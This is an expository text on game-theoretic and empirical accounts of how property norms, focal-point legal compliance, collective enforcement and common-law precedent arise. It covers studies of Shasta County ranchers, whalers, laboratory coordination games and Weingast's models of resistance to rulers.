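If everyone yielded, each player would get 25, but a player who switched to fighting would get 50. If everyone fought, each would get −25, and a player who switched to yielding would get 0. Without a convention, behaviour settles where fighting and yielding bring the same average payoff. When a share p of players fight, fighting brings −25p + 50(1 − p) on average and yielding brings 25(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, and everyone then averages 12.5.

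Now suppose that one player in each encounter already possesses the prize, and that everyone is the possessor half the time. If they all follow the rule "the possessor fights, the newcomer yields", nobody ever has to fight. Each player gets 50 as possessor and 0 as newcomer, which averages 25. A player who tries something else against people who follow the rule does worse:

- always fighting brings 50 as possessor and −25 as newcomer, an average of 12.5;
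- always yielding brings 25 as possessor, because the newcomer yields too and they share, and 0 as newcomer, an average of 12.5.

The rule can thus persist even if nobody thinks that possessors deserve what they have. But it depends on the players being fairly evenly matched. A newcomer who wins with probability q gains by attacking if 50q − 100(1 − q) is more than 0, which requires q to be above two-thirds. The rule also depends on fighting being harmful enough. If the loss from an injury were less than 50, even a newcomer with an equal chance of winning would attack.

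The reverse rule, under which possessors always yield and newcomers always fight, works just as well on paper. Players who follow it again average 25, and a player who instead always fights or always yields again averages 12.5. So the payoffs explain how a rule about possession could last, but not why people follow the one that favors possessors.

The familiar rule, that newcomers yield to possessors, may be less arbitrary than the symmetrical game suggests, because possessors often have an advantage. Friedman notes that people can control their own bodies more easily than anyone else can, and that they may know their own land well enough to defend it better. If possessors usually win, newcomers will learn to yield even before there is a convention. Possession also comes readily to mind, since people grow attached to what they have, as Hume says in a passage quoted in Schlicht's *Hume's Counterpoint*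 (1995). The reverse rule would be wasteful, since anyone who took a field would lose it to the next arrival and nobody would have a reason to plant it. But that waste wouldn't make the rule unstable, because a possessor who resisted would still face newcomers who expected her to give way.

### Ranchers who ignored the law

These models show only that order without a court is possible. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the law professor Ellickson (1986) studied how real neighbours settled disputes over straying cattle in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California. In most of the county, which was "open range", ranchers usually did not have to pay for damage their cattle did by wandering onto unfenced land. In the "closed range" areas, they had to pay even if they had not been careless. The county had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945. The economist Ronald Coase had used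 the example of a rancher and a farmer to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would bargain from their legal rights and reach the same use of the land whatever those rights were. Ellickson wanted to know whether neighbours in Shasta County did this.

Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners, and the others were with people such as judges, lawyers, county officials and insurance adjusters. He checked their accounts against court files, and against aerial photographs taken before and after the county closed the range in one area. The sample was small and not random. He thought it probably contained too many older, established and cooperative residents, and he suspected that a few people had made their own conduct in past quarrels sound better than it was.

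Nearly everyone agreed that an owner was responsible for what his animals did, whether the range was open or closed. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, though a recent political fight over the issue had probably made them unusually well informed. Few of them knew the law in any detail. Lawyers and insurance adjusters knew less than the landowners about where the closed areas were.

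In practice, a landowner who found a stray was expected to phone its owner, who would apologise and fetch it. People put up with small losses because they expected to cause some themselves. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's animal for months without asking for money. They kept a rough mental account of favours and harms involving water, fences and fire-fighting as well as cattle. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's herd and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

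People who fell too far behind in these accounts first faced gossip. If that failed, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, although this was a crime. In most years nobody in the county sued over damage by stray livestock, and residents considered it bad manners to sue.

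Ellickson concluded that the neighbours cooperated much as Coase had expected, but for a different reason. They ignored the law because learning and using it was not worth the trouble for such small disputes. Officials still played a part, sometimes phoning the owners of stray cattle, and county supervisors warned troublesome ranchers that they might close the range. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book on the subject, notes that he sometimes suggests that law does affect informal order. The study shows that people can maintain a rule that differs from the legal one, but not that they could have done so without any law.

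### Rules for disputed whales and none for saving them

Whalers had far less access to courts. Between about 1750 and 1870, ships from several countries hunted the same waters, and a single whale could be worth several times an American family's yearly income. One crew might harpoon a whale that then escaped and was caught by another crew. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, used court reports, journals and books such as *Moby-Dick* to work out who got to keep such a whale.

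British whalers off Greenland followed a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish". A whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them, and once it was loose anyone could take it. These whalers hunted right whales, which are slow and docile, so a line usually held. American whalers tended to follow a different rule, "iron holds the whale". The first crew to lodge a harpoon in a whale could claim it even without a line, if they kept up the chase. Ellickson thought this rule suited sperm whales, which dive deep, fight hard and swim in groups. A crew that found a group could quickly attach floats to several whales and come back for them later. Around the Galápagos Islands, the ship that attached the float and the ship that took the whale each got half.

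Ellickson hypothesised that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' wealth, meaning norms that minimise the combined cost of settling disputes and missing opportunities for gain. A group is close-knit if its members deal with one another continually and can watch and punish one another. Whalers were close-knit because they came from a few small ports and often visited each other's ships at sea. In about a dozen British and American cases, judges accepted the whalers' customs whenever the parties could prove them. At least four of the five reported American cases about who owned whales at sea concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when the industry was beginning to decline. Ellickson suggests that captains who expected to leave the trade had less reason to stay on good terms with the others, much as cooperation breaks down when players know that a repeated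 game is about to end.

None of these norms limited how many whales people killed, and the whalers emptied one hunting ground after another. *A Positive Account of Property Rights* explains this by distinguishing local from global efficiency. A norm is locally efficient if no two people who follow it could switch to another norm between themselves and make one of them better off without making the other worse off. It is globally efficient if no other norm would make someone better off and nobody worse off if everyone switched to it.

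Two captains who agree on how to settle a dispute over a whale both benefit, whatever other captains do. But an agreement to spare young whales benefits its members only if enough captains join. Suppose there are 100 ships, and a captain who spares a young whale gives up 10 now but later adds 0.5 to the earnings of every ship, including his own. If two captains spare one whale each, each gives up 10 and gains only 1. If all 100 do so, each gives up 10 and gains 50. Members come out ahead once there are more than 20 of them, but even then each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

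Friedman thought that efficient norms usually begin between pairs of people or within small groups, and spread as those groups prosper, recruit members and attract imitators. A norm that helps nobody until nearly everyone follows it has no way to start. The history of whaling fits this prediction well. *Navigating the Commons* finds severe overuse in American whaling, with substantial losses of efficiency between 1820 and 1850.

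Ellickson offered other explanations for the lack of quotas. Quotas would have required scientific knowledge of how whales breed and a way to monitor catches worldwide, which a formal organisation might have managed better than a group of captains. New Englanders may also have wanted to take the whales before competitors from other ports did. If so, having no limit may have served the group at the expense of outsiders.

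### Can the theory predict which rule will win?

According to Friedman's theory, people defend the boundary that is unique under their shared way of classifying things. To predict that boundary, an observer has to know how they classify things before seeing where they draw the line. Suppose a stream, a ridge and an old wall all lie between two farms. The theory alone does not pick one of them. If the observer sees the neighbours choose the stream and only then concludes that it stood out most, no outcome could count against the theory.

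Shasta County is an example of this problem. Its landowners followed the rule that "an owner is responsible for his animals." An observer might reasonably have expected them to use the line on the official map instead, since it was clear and most of them knew which side of it they were on. Friedman's theory did not predict which they would choose, although it is easy to say afterwards that the rule about animals was simpler and applied everywhere.

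Ellickson acknowledged that he had explained the whaling norms after the fact, and that successful predictions would have been better evidence. He thought his hypothesis could at least rule out some norms, such as letting a ship with a stronger line pull a whale away from the crew that had caught it, or giving exclusive rights to the first ship to lower a boat. Even this is uncertain, because one historian reports that whalers in the western Arctic had agreed to defer to the first boat in the water, though they tended to ignore the agreement when whales were scarce. Ellickson considered the evidence for this agreement weak.

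Other historical evidence fits Ellickson's account less well. The historian Robert Deal argues in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* that British whaling rules were less settled than Ellickson believed, and that lawyers and judges helped to create them. A longer work, also called *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, disputes Ellickson's explanation of the American rule. It dates "iron holds the whale" to the middle of the eighteenth century or earlier, when Americans were hunting right whales and bowheads in the North Atlantic. On this account, they kept the rule when they turned to sperm whales. Part of Ellickson's explanation might still hold, since he also connected the rule with the use of floats, which early New Englanders had copied from Native Americans. But if the dates are right, the best-known example of a norm adapting to new prey may be a case of people keeping a rule they already had.

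Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012). Groups of six students hunted circles that moved around a screen and were worth $1 each. If two players caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the rest was lost. Players could buy a plain line for 10 cents, or pay 20 cents for one that marked the circle with their colour. Some groups hunted prey that was easy to catch, like right whales, while others hunted faster prey that often escaped, like sperm whales. The researchers predicted beforehand that the first groups would favour "fast-fish, loose-fish" and the second "iron holds the whale".

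These predictions failed. Only three of the 12 groups developed a rule that prevented most of the waste, and all three were hunting the easy prey. Every group that hunted the difficult prey followed "fast-fish, loose-fish" more often, the rule predicted to suit that prey less.

The researchers then ran another experiment, in which they put pairs of students who had rarely interfered with each other's catches into "considerate" groups, and pairs who had often done so into "inconsiderate" groups. With easy prey, the considerate groups threw about nine wasteful lines each over six rounds, compared with about 29 in the inconsiderate groups. Five of the six considerate groups relied heavily on "fast-fish, loose-fish", as predicted. When the prey became harder to catch, conflict increased in some of these groups, but they did not move towards the other rule over the remaining 13 rounds. The results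 support the idea that only some groups can sustain a rule more strongly than the idea that the prey determines which rule they choose.

The players could also chat between rounds, and their messages are evidence about Friedman's claim that agreements enforce themselves. In all three successful groups in the first experiment, somebody proposed leaving a circle to whoever had hit it first, and others agreed. One of these groups decided to steal only from a player called Green until Green stopped stealing, which eventually worked. But players in one of the inconsiderate groups also agreed not to steal from each other, and the group kept wasting much of its catch. An agreement seems to help, but people must still be willing to keep it and punish those who break it.

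### When people classify things differently

Friedman predicted that violence would be especially likely where cultures meet, because people who see the world in different ways may each defend a boundary that the other does not recognise. This prediction does not require an observer to guess the focal point. He did not test it, but a smaller quarrel in one of the groups that Wilson and colleagues studied shows how it could happen. A player called Green had marked a circle green, but it escaped and another player, Teal, caught it. Green demanded half because the circle was green, and Teal refused because Green had lost it. Each was following a rule that real whalers had used, and by that rule the other player was in the wrong.

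People who know the same custom can still disagree about what kind of case they are facing. Deal describes a dispute from July 1812, when the English captain William Scoresby sent his boats to help another ship, the John, with a whale it had harpooned. The John's harpoon came out, and Scoresby's men caught the whale. They said it had been loose and was therefore theirs. Scoresby agreed that this was the custom, but thought honour required him to hand the whale over because his men had been chasing it for the John. He may not have been impartial, since the captain of the John was his father.

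The two disputes in Shasta County in which victims of stray cattle turned to lawyers both involved people whom neighbours regarded as outsiders or eccentrics. This may be because they classified trespass differently from everyone else, or because outsiders have fewer continuing relationships to protect. Ellickson did not try to separate the two explanations.

Sometimes a court has to decide which whaling norm applies. In a case from the Greenland fishery, Inuit hunters working for one company had attached a float to a whale, which a rival crew then took. Under "iron holds the whale", the company might have kept its claim if the hunters were still in pursuit. In 1862 the court decided for the rival, because nobody had proved an exception to "fast-fish, loose-fish" in those waters.

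## How law coordinates those who obey and those who punish

A judge who decides which crew owns a whale can also order the other crew to pay for it. Most economists who study law have treated this power as the reason people obey, since a penalty can outweigh what someone gains by breaking a rule. Psychologists and sociologists have put more weight on legitimacy, people's sense that the law has a right to their obedience. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the law professor Richard McAdams (2000) argued that a legal rule can also change what people do by changing what they expect others to do. Scholars call this effect expressive because it depends on what the law states, not on any penalty.

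McAdams's simplest case is a country whose drivers have not yet settled on a side of the road. The government announces "drive on the right" and attaches no penalty. Anyone who thinks that other drivers have heard the announcement has a good reason to keep right. Nobody loses under this rule, but most legal disputes have a loser, so McAdams had to explain why the loser would comply.

### Who goes first at a crossroads

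He borrowed his answer from Schelling. Suppose the traffic light fails at a busy crossroads and a passer-by starts directing traffic. Drivers A and B are approaching on different roads. Each wants to go first but would rather wait than crash, much like the players in the hawk-dove game. The passer-by waves A on and holds up a hand to B. She has no authority and cannot fine anybody. But B can see that A has seen the signal, so he expects A to keep going, and his best reply is to stop. A expects B to stop, so A drives on.

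A right-of-way rule can coordinate drivers at every crossroads without a passer-by to direct them. If the law gives priority to the driver coming from the right, and both drivers know it, the one on the left expects the other to go first. He will therefore give way, even though he may prefer the opposite rule and even if he is sure that no police officer is nearby.

The rule drivers expect each other to follow may differ slightly from the statute. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, mentions a Google self-driving car that got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, while human drivers tend to inch forward.

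In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), McAdams and the psychologist and law professor Janice Nadler explain when a legal rule can work like this. Both sides must want to avoid the same outcome, such as a fight, a shouting match or a lawsuit that would cost more than the thing in dispute. Someone who would rather fight than give way has no reason to defer to a rule that only helps her predict what the other side will do. People must also know the rule and understand it the same way, and no alternative, such as an older norm, can stand out more.

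These conditions can hold even where the basic problem is a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams and Nadler imagine people living around a bay who are catching too many fish. They could limit the number of licences, the size of each person's catch or the number of fishing days. Everybody might prefer any of these limits to none and still disagree about which is best. A law that sets one of these limits establishes what counts as cheating.

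### Following a spinner

This theory is hard to test on real laws because they usually also carry penalties and some legitimacy. McAdams and Nadler's *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003; journal version 2005) therefore began with an experiment that did not mention law. In it, 95 students played about nine rounds of a hawk-dove game, with a different anonymous opponent each time. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

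Before a shared signal appears, both players would gain on average by agreeing to follow it, like the diners who watched the same coin. Each would expect $1 a round, compared with 50 cents in the equilibrium where each insists half the time. Once the signal appears, the player who has to yield gets nothing if both obey, less than the 50 cents she could expect without it. Legal disputes are often like this. Both sides may benefit from having a rule, but by the time they are in dispute, one of them knows that the rule favours the other.

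Some groups received no signal. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round to indicate who should insist and who should yield. In a third set of groups, a participant chosen by lottery wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. In the last set, the writer was the participant with the highest score on a quiz about a recent election. The researchers had secretly told these writers what to write, so that every group with a signal got comparable recommendations. All the players were told they could ignore the recommendations.

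| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (choices compared with what a signal would have recommended) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

Even the spinner made a clear difference. Assuming the two players in a pair acted independently, both followed the spinner about 42% of the time and the quiz winner about 58% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance. Players were less willing to insist than to yield, but a recommendation increased both by similar amounts. They also came to see the recommended choice as fair. On a seven-point scale, they rated opponents who followed the signal at 5.3 and those who ignored it at 4.5, and they particularly disliked opponents who insisted when the recommendation was to yield.

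The evidence that merit matters is much weaker. Players followed the quiz winners significantly more often than the spinner, but only the comparison between the two kinds of leader isolates merit. Players followed one kind just two percentage points more often than the other, which could easily be chance. Winning a quiz may give a leader too little authority for us to learn much about judges or elected legislators. There were also only two sessions of each kind, so the mood of a particular group could have affected the results.

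The spinner worked better than the letters X and Y did for Crawford and his colleagues, probably because each spin indicated which player should insist. The signal may have worked because players expected their opponents to follow it, as the theory requires, or just because it made them think of the recommended choice.

### A stolen cat and an unfinished contract

In their later study, McAdams and Nadler tested whether an actual legal rule would have the same effect. They asked 361 adults to imagine that someone had stolen their kitten and sold it to a stranger, Morgan, who knew nothing of the theft. A neutral person was now looking after the cat. Without knowing the other's choice, the participant and Morgan each had to write down whether they would insist on keeping the cat or give in.

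Some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case. Others read that an old case made Morgan the owner, but that a lawsuit would cost too much and the police would not get involved. In one version, if both people insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might put it down. This was the worst outcome for both, so each would rather give in if the other was going to insist. In the other version, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away. Both people slightly preferred this to giving in while the other insisted, which made the dispute a prisoner's dilemma in which each should insist whatever the other did.

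If people obey a law because they respect it, the old case should matter in both versions. If they obey because the law helps them predict what Morgan will do, the old case should matter only in the version where the cat's life is at risk.

In a second study, 92 law students took part in a contract negotiation. The two sides had agreed on everything except how much a party would have to pay for breaking the contract. In some versions, the other side's preference was also the legal default, the rule that applies only if the parties don't choose another. The table shows how many people insisted on their own preference in each study.

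| | No rule favours the other side | The law favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, coordination version | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination version | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The law reduced insistence by 17 points in the coordination version of the cat dispute and by 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma. The estimated focal effect is the difference, 15 points. In the contract study, it is 18 points. This pattern fits the theory, but only the contract study clearly supports it. In the cat study, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). McAdams and Nadler attributed this to the sample size, but wrote as if both studies had confirmed their claim.

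Participants in the two studies had no real cat or contract at stake, and both studies deliberately gave the law little legitimacy. Those who said they had chosen what they deserved almost entirely ignored the law, even when the cat might die. A focal point may therefore have little influence on people who feel strongly that they are in the right, as many do in real disputes.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. McAdams and Nadler cite an earlier study of the International Court of Justice by Tom Ginsburg and McAdams. The court has no police force of its own, and states were most likely to comply with its decisions when their dispute involved a need to coordinate.

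### Punishment that needs company

A driver has a good reason to follow a right-of-way rule, because ignoring it may cause a crash. A merchant who cheats a customer suffers no similar harm unless somebody punishes him, and one person's punishment may be too weak to matter. Collective enforcement is punishment that works only if enough people take part.

Suppose ten merchants deal with the same supplier, who has cheated one of them. If at least six merchants boycott him, he will be more honest in future, which is worth 5 to every merchant, including those who stayed out. Each merchant who joins the boycott loses 2 in trade. If the boycott succeeds, the merchants who joined stop doing favours for those who stayed out, each of whom loses 3 as a result.

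If all ten merchants join the boycott, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. A merchant who dropped out would get 5 − 3 = 2, so nobody wants to leave. If none join, each gets 0, and a merchant who boycotted the supplier alone would get −2, so nobody wants to start. Both outcomes are stable, even though the merchants, the supplier and the offence are the same in each.

A merchant's decision depends on how many others she expects to join. The table shows her average payoff if each of the other nine has the same chance of joining, independently of the rest.

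| Chance that each of the others joins | She joins | She stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.97 |

A fairly small change in her expectations, from 40% to 60%, is enough to change her decision. If the other merchants reason the same way, her new expectation will prove correct.

The penalty for absentees is essential to this result. Without it, a merchant who dropped out of a boycott of ten would get 5 instead of 3, since the other nine would succeed without her. Others would have the same reason to leave, until only six remained and each of them was needed. A boycott of exactly six is stable, but every merchant would prefer to be one of the four outside it. Withdrawing favours from absentees is also a punishment that merchants must join, but it is easier to sustain because each of them gives up so little by joining.

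### Restraining a ruler

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) argued that citizens face a coordination problem when they try to protect their rights. A ruler can survive resistance from one group of citizens but not from all groups at once. Whether he respects their rights therefore depends on whether each group expects the others to resist.

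Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 8. The ruler tries to take 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

| | B resists | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| A submits | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a coordination game, and A should resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. A ruler can make joint resistance harder by taking 3 from B alone and giving 1 of it to A. If B resists, A now gets 7 by helping and 9 by standing aside. If the groups meet the ruler only once, A will stand aside and B will submit.

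A might still help if she expects to need B's help later. Suppose that if she stands aside, neither group will ever help the other again, and in every later round the ruler will rob one of them at random and share the proceeds with the other. Each group will then average 7 per round instead of 8. Helping costs A 2 now and saves her 1 in each later round, so she will help only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least two-thirds. If the ruler would instead rob both groups every time, a δ of 0.4 would be enough. By rewarding one group at the other's expense, he gives each less reason to defend the other.

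Even patient groups have to agree on when to resist. Group A may think a special tax on group B is legitimate, while B regards it as theft. Weingast thought groups were unlikely to resolve such differences unless something gave them a common standard, such as a constitution or a pact between rival leaders. One of his examples is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. The Tories had largely stood by while the Crown attacked the political rights of their rivals, the Whigs. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined to replace him, and the Declaration of Rights set out what no future king could do.

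Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, apply the argument to the United States, whose constitution has lasted more than two centuries, while most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a durable constitution gives citizens focal points for resisting officials who break the rules, and lowers the stakes of politics so that losing an election does not threaten everything a group has. The clause that requires the government to pay for property it takes may do both, because it reduces what the losers have to fear and makes taking property without paying a breach that other groups can recognise.

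Experiments by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui suggest that communication does more than repeated interaction to help people resist a leader together. In their game, a leader can take money from one player and share it with another, and the two players then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) found that repeated play was far from enough to deter leaders, even though it makes joint resistance possible in theory. Messages between the players helped much more, particularly when the player who stood to gain from the theft stated her intentions. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15% with more restricted messages to 58% when players could write freely.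 Cason and Mui found similar rates of resistance in another study with groups in place of individual players.

A ruler may even benefit from giving his supporters the means to act against him. The economist Roger Myerson (2019) notes that a leader who has won power is tempted not to pay the people who helped him. If he can cheat them one at a time, few will risk much on his behalf. They have more reason to believe his promises if he gathers them in a court or council that could bring him down. In Myerson's model, leaders who accept this check can recruit more support than absolute rulers can.

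These models usually leave the ruler with few ways to break up a coalition once it has formed. Bandeira (2024) notes that the people meant to enforce a constitution may respond to bribes or threats of violence. In the example above, the ruler could stop A from helping by offering her a larger share, or by raising the cost of resistance above 1. A would know that the ruler had broken a clear rule, but she might still have good reasons to do nothing.

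### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

The ten merchants all knew that the supplier had cheated, but in practice they might disagree about whether he had. Suppose all ten are willing to punish cheating, but each has only an even chance of seeing this delivery as a breach. The chance that at least six will see it that way is about 38%. A group willing to punish can therefore leave most offences of this kind unpunished.

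Weingast and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield modeled this problem in 2012. In their model, a seller has two customers, and no police force or court can compel him to perform. Each customer judges his performance by her own standards, which the others cannot see. One may keep so little stock that a short delay closes her factory, while the other would hardly notice the delay. If each boycotted the seller according to her own standards, he could not tell what to avoid, and neither customer would know when the other wanted help punishing him.

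Hadfield and Weingast's solution, which they call a common logic, is a public institution that classifies actions as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. Their examples include English common law, rabbinical teachings, and village customs as the elders explain them. The institution's past decisions must be clear enough for all three parties to predict how it will classify a new case.

Suppose a customer pays 60 for an order worth 100 to her. Filling it properly costs the seller 30, which he can save by sending something worthless. The discount factor is 0.9. If only the customer he cheated stays away for the next round, he loses a profit of 30, worth 27 to him today, so cheating pays. If both customers stay away, cheating leaves him worse off, because he loses 54 in today's terms to save 30.

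The other customer needs a reason to join the boycott. Suppose that, without the threat of a boycott, one order in five would arrive worthless. She would still make an average profit of 20 per round (80 minus the price of 60), which she gives up when she boycotts. If boycotts protected her from every bad delivery, she would gain 20 in each later round, which is worth 180 today. She should therefore join if the institution would recognise at least one in nine of the wrongs she might suffer. If only one order in twenty would go bad, a boycott would cost her 35 and full protection would be worth only 45, so the institution would have to recognise at least 78% of her grievances. These thresholds assume that she is sure the other will join too, and any doubt raises them.

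This explains why she might want a system of boycotts, but once the seller has cheated somebody else, she could save money by not joining the boycott. In the model, the others would take this as a sign that the system no longer served her interests. They would stop expecting her to join, the seller would stop fearing a boycott, and she would lose her own protection. The argument is strongest when a boycott needs everybody to take part. If one merchant out of ten stayed out, the others could infer much less from it, especially if six were enough for a boycott, so larger groups probably need some additional pressure on absentees.

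Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain some familiar features of law. Customers will support an institution only if they expect it to protect them too, so its rules must be general and not depend on who is complaining. The rules must also be fairly stable, or customers will learn little from a boycott about whether they would be protected later. And people with unusual needs must be able to argue that the rules should cover them. The institution can also deliberately change what counts as a wrong, which distinguishes it from the kind of custom Ellickson found in Shasta County. *What is Law?*, a commentary on the model from Truth on the Market, places the model in a broader effort to show that law does not require a state. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) continues that effort.

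The model shows that a legal order can exist without a central enforcer, but not how one would begin or how often one would survive.

### Whether this is coercion by another name

In *The Force of Law* (2015), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that people rarely obey the law for its own sake, and instead do what they want or think is right unless something external stops them. He saw no evidence that people willingly follow a law they believe is mistaken. He thought that if a law works by making neighbours disapprove of smokers, the state is merely "outsourcing its coercive power to private actors."

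Nadler, who helped test the theory she is defending, replies that Schauer stretches the word "coercion" too far. A driver at a stop sign wants to avoid a collision. He can predict from the law what the other driver will probably do, and it would be odd to say that this forces him to stop. Someone starting a small business may just want to know which forms to fill in. If all social influence counts as coercion, she argues, the term loses its meaning. But she agrees that people with strong feelings, such as parents who fear vaccines, usually comply because of sanctions.

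The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schauer's account has to count the fear of a crash at a crossroads as coercion, which makes the claim that law needs coercion almost empty. Boycotts and rebellions, by contrast, are plainly coercive. Models of collective enforcement explain how people can organise this coercion without a state, but not how they could do without coercion. McAdams never claimed that sanctions were unnecessary or less important than the focal effect.

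The effects of sanctions and focal points can also be hard to separate. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter in which groups often failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone. Bohnet and Cooter then introduced a 10% chance of a 200-cent fine for the inferior choice, and added 20 cents to its payoff so the average return stayed the same. More people made the better choice. They may have disliked the risk, or the word "punished" may have suggested what others would do. Real fines too small to deter anyone could also work by suggesting what others will do.

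People often don't know the law, which is a more awkward problem for the focal point theory. Nadler cites research in which people assumed the law was what they thought it should be. A rule cannot change what people expect of each other if few of them know it, although a public judgment might still do so for the two sides in a particular case.

### What the models leave open

The law professor Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, recalls that legal scholars were enthusiastic about game-theoretic models of norms in the 1990s but that the field later lost momentum. One reason, he thinks, is that the models "seemed to be able to explain too much." They are better at showing that rational people could cooperate than at showing that they would. For example, the model can explain the ten merchants' behavior whether or not they boycott the supplier.

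The best reply is to derive predictions that could fail. McAdams and Nadler did this by predicting that the law would matter more in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma, and Cason and Mui did it by changing what players could say to each other. Posner himself praises McAdams's 2015 book for being careful about how far a government can influence behaviour by making one outcome stand out. But these tests concern small, simple games, and nobody can yet use the models to calculate how many people in a whole society would have to lose confidence in a law before the rest stopped enforcing it.

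It is also unclear whether the focal point is usually a single rule or the legal system as a whole. If each rule is a separate focal point, a government can abolish one without much effect on the others. If people coordinate on whatever the courts or the legislature decide, they may accept a new rule quickly, but a ruler who openly defies the courts may make people doubt every other rule. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* takes a view close to the second, treating political institutions as the equilibrium that people have settled on in a more basic game. The customers in Hadfield and Weingast's model likewise support an institution, including its decisions that don't benefit them.

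The spinner experiment fits this view too. The recommendation changed from round to round, so players who regularly followed it were coordinating on the spinner rather than on any one outcome. But the ranchers of Shasta County ignored the law on stray cattle while living under the county's courts and property deeds. People can apparently make an exception for one rule without abandoning the system, at least when they have their own norm to replace it. An exception that strips a group of its property is more dangerous if other groups see it as a sign that the courts will no longer protect them either. Whether they do depends partly on whether the change came through a procedure they already accept.

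## How common-law rules form, and what slows their revision

Lawsuits create common-law rules and are one accepted way to change them. The disputes that create rules often seem to matter only to the two sides. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court of California decided a case about an overturned truck with defective brakes. The buyer, Seely, was unhurt and lost no other property, but he wanted the manufacturer to pay for repairs and lost profits. He sued in contract, the law of broken promises, and in tort, the law of wrongful harm, which applies even between people who have promised each other nothing. The court held that he could recover under the manufacturer's warranty, which counts as a promise, but not in tort.

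Seely's case gave the economic loss rule its modern form. Under this rule, people who have lost only money cannot sue in tort, but they can if they have also suffered an injury or damage to other property. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, traced the rule in the American construction industry, where courts began to apply it in the 1970s. If a builder fits windows badly and rain gets in, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but she can sue over any furniture the rain ruins. The usual argument for the rule is that owners and builders can sign contracts and know their own business better than a judge does.

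The Californian judges had older cases to draw on. A court without any may look at what people already do, as judges did when whalers could prove their customs. Once a court adopts a custom, outsiders can look up its wording, and everyone has a reason to expect the next court to apply it.

### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A later court can follow a precedent, or distinguish it by pointing to a factual difference that justifies another result. Distinguishing a precedent leaves the old rule in force. A sufficiently senior court can also overrule the precedent and replace its rule. *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (Burrows, 2024), a lecture by one of that court's justices, defines the binding part of a decision as the rule that explains its result. The reasoning behind the rule is not binding, so a court can reject the reasoning and keep the rule.

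The English law on economic loss shows that a rule can outlast the reasoning behind it. In *Anns v Merton* (1977), tenants found cracks in the walls of their flats. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a council's building inspectors owed tenants a duty in tort for the money they lost through defective foundations. Later cases rejected the general test the Lords had used, but the inspectors' duty survived until the Lords overruled *Anns* 13 years later. For part of that time, lawyers knew that the courts had abandoned the reasoning but still had to advise councils that the duty existed.

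### Why litigants and judges follow earlier cases

Suppose a customer claims 100 from a builder, and a trial would cost each side 30. If both think she has an 80% chance of winning, she expects to gain 80 − 30 = 50 from a trial, and the builder expects to lose 80 + 30 = 110. Both would be better off settling for any sum between 50 and 110. If the law were so unclear that she put her chances at 90% and he put them at 20%, she would want at least 60 and he would offer at most 50, so they would go to court. A precedent brings their predictions closer together, and can do so even if both think the rule is a bad one.

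Judges have their own reasons to follow precedents they dislike. A lower court that ignores one risks being reversed by a higher court. The highest courts do not face this risk, but *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998), a survey of economic work on the subject, describes a theory by O'Hara that would apply to them too. Each judge wants her decisions to shape the law, so she follows her colleagues' precedents because they would otherwise ignore hers. On this account, precedent is itself a convention among judges, sustained by the same kind of threat as cooperation between the two building firms. The theory works only if judges care about their long-term influence and can tell when a colleague has departed from precedent. Such departures are hard to detect because a judge can almost always claim that the case before her differs from the earlier one.

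### An order nobody designed

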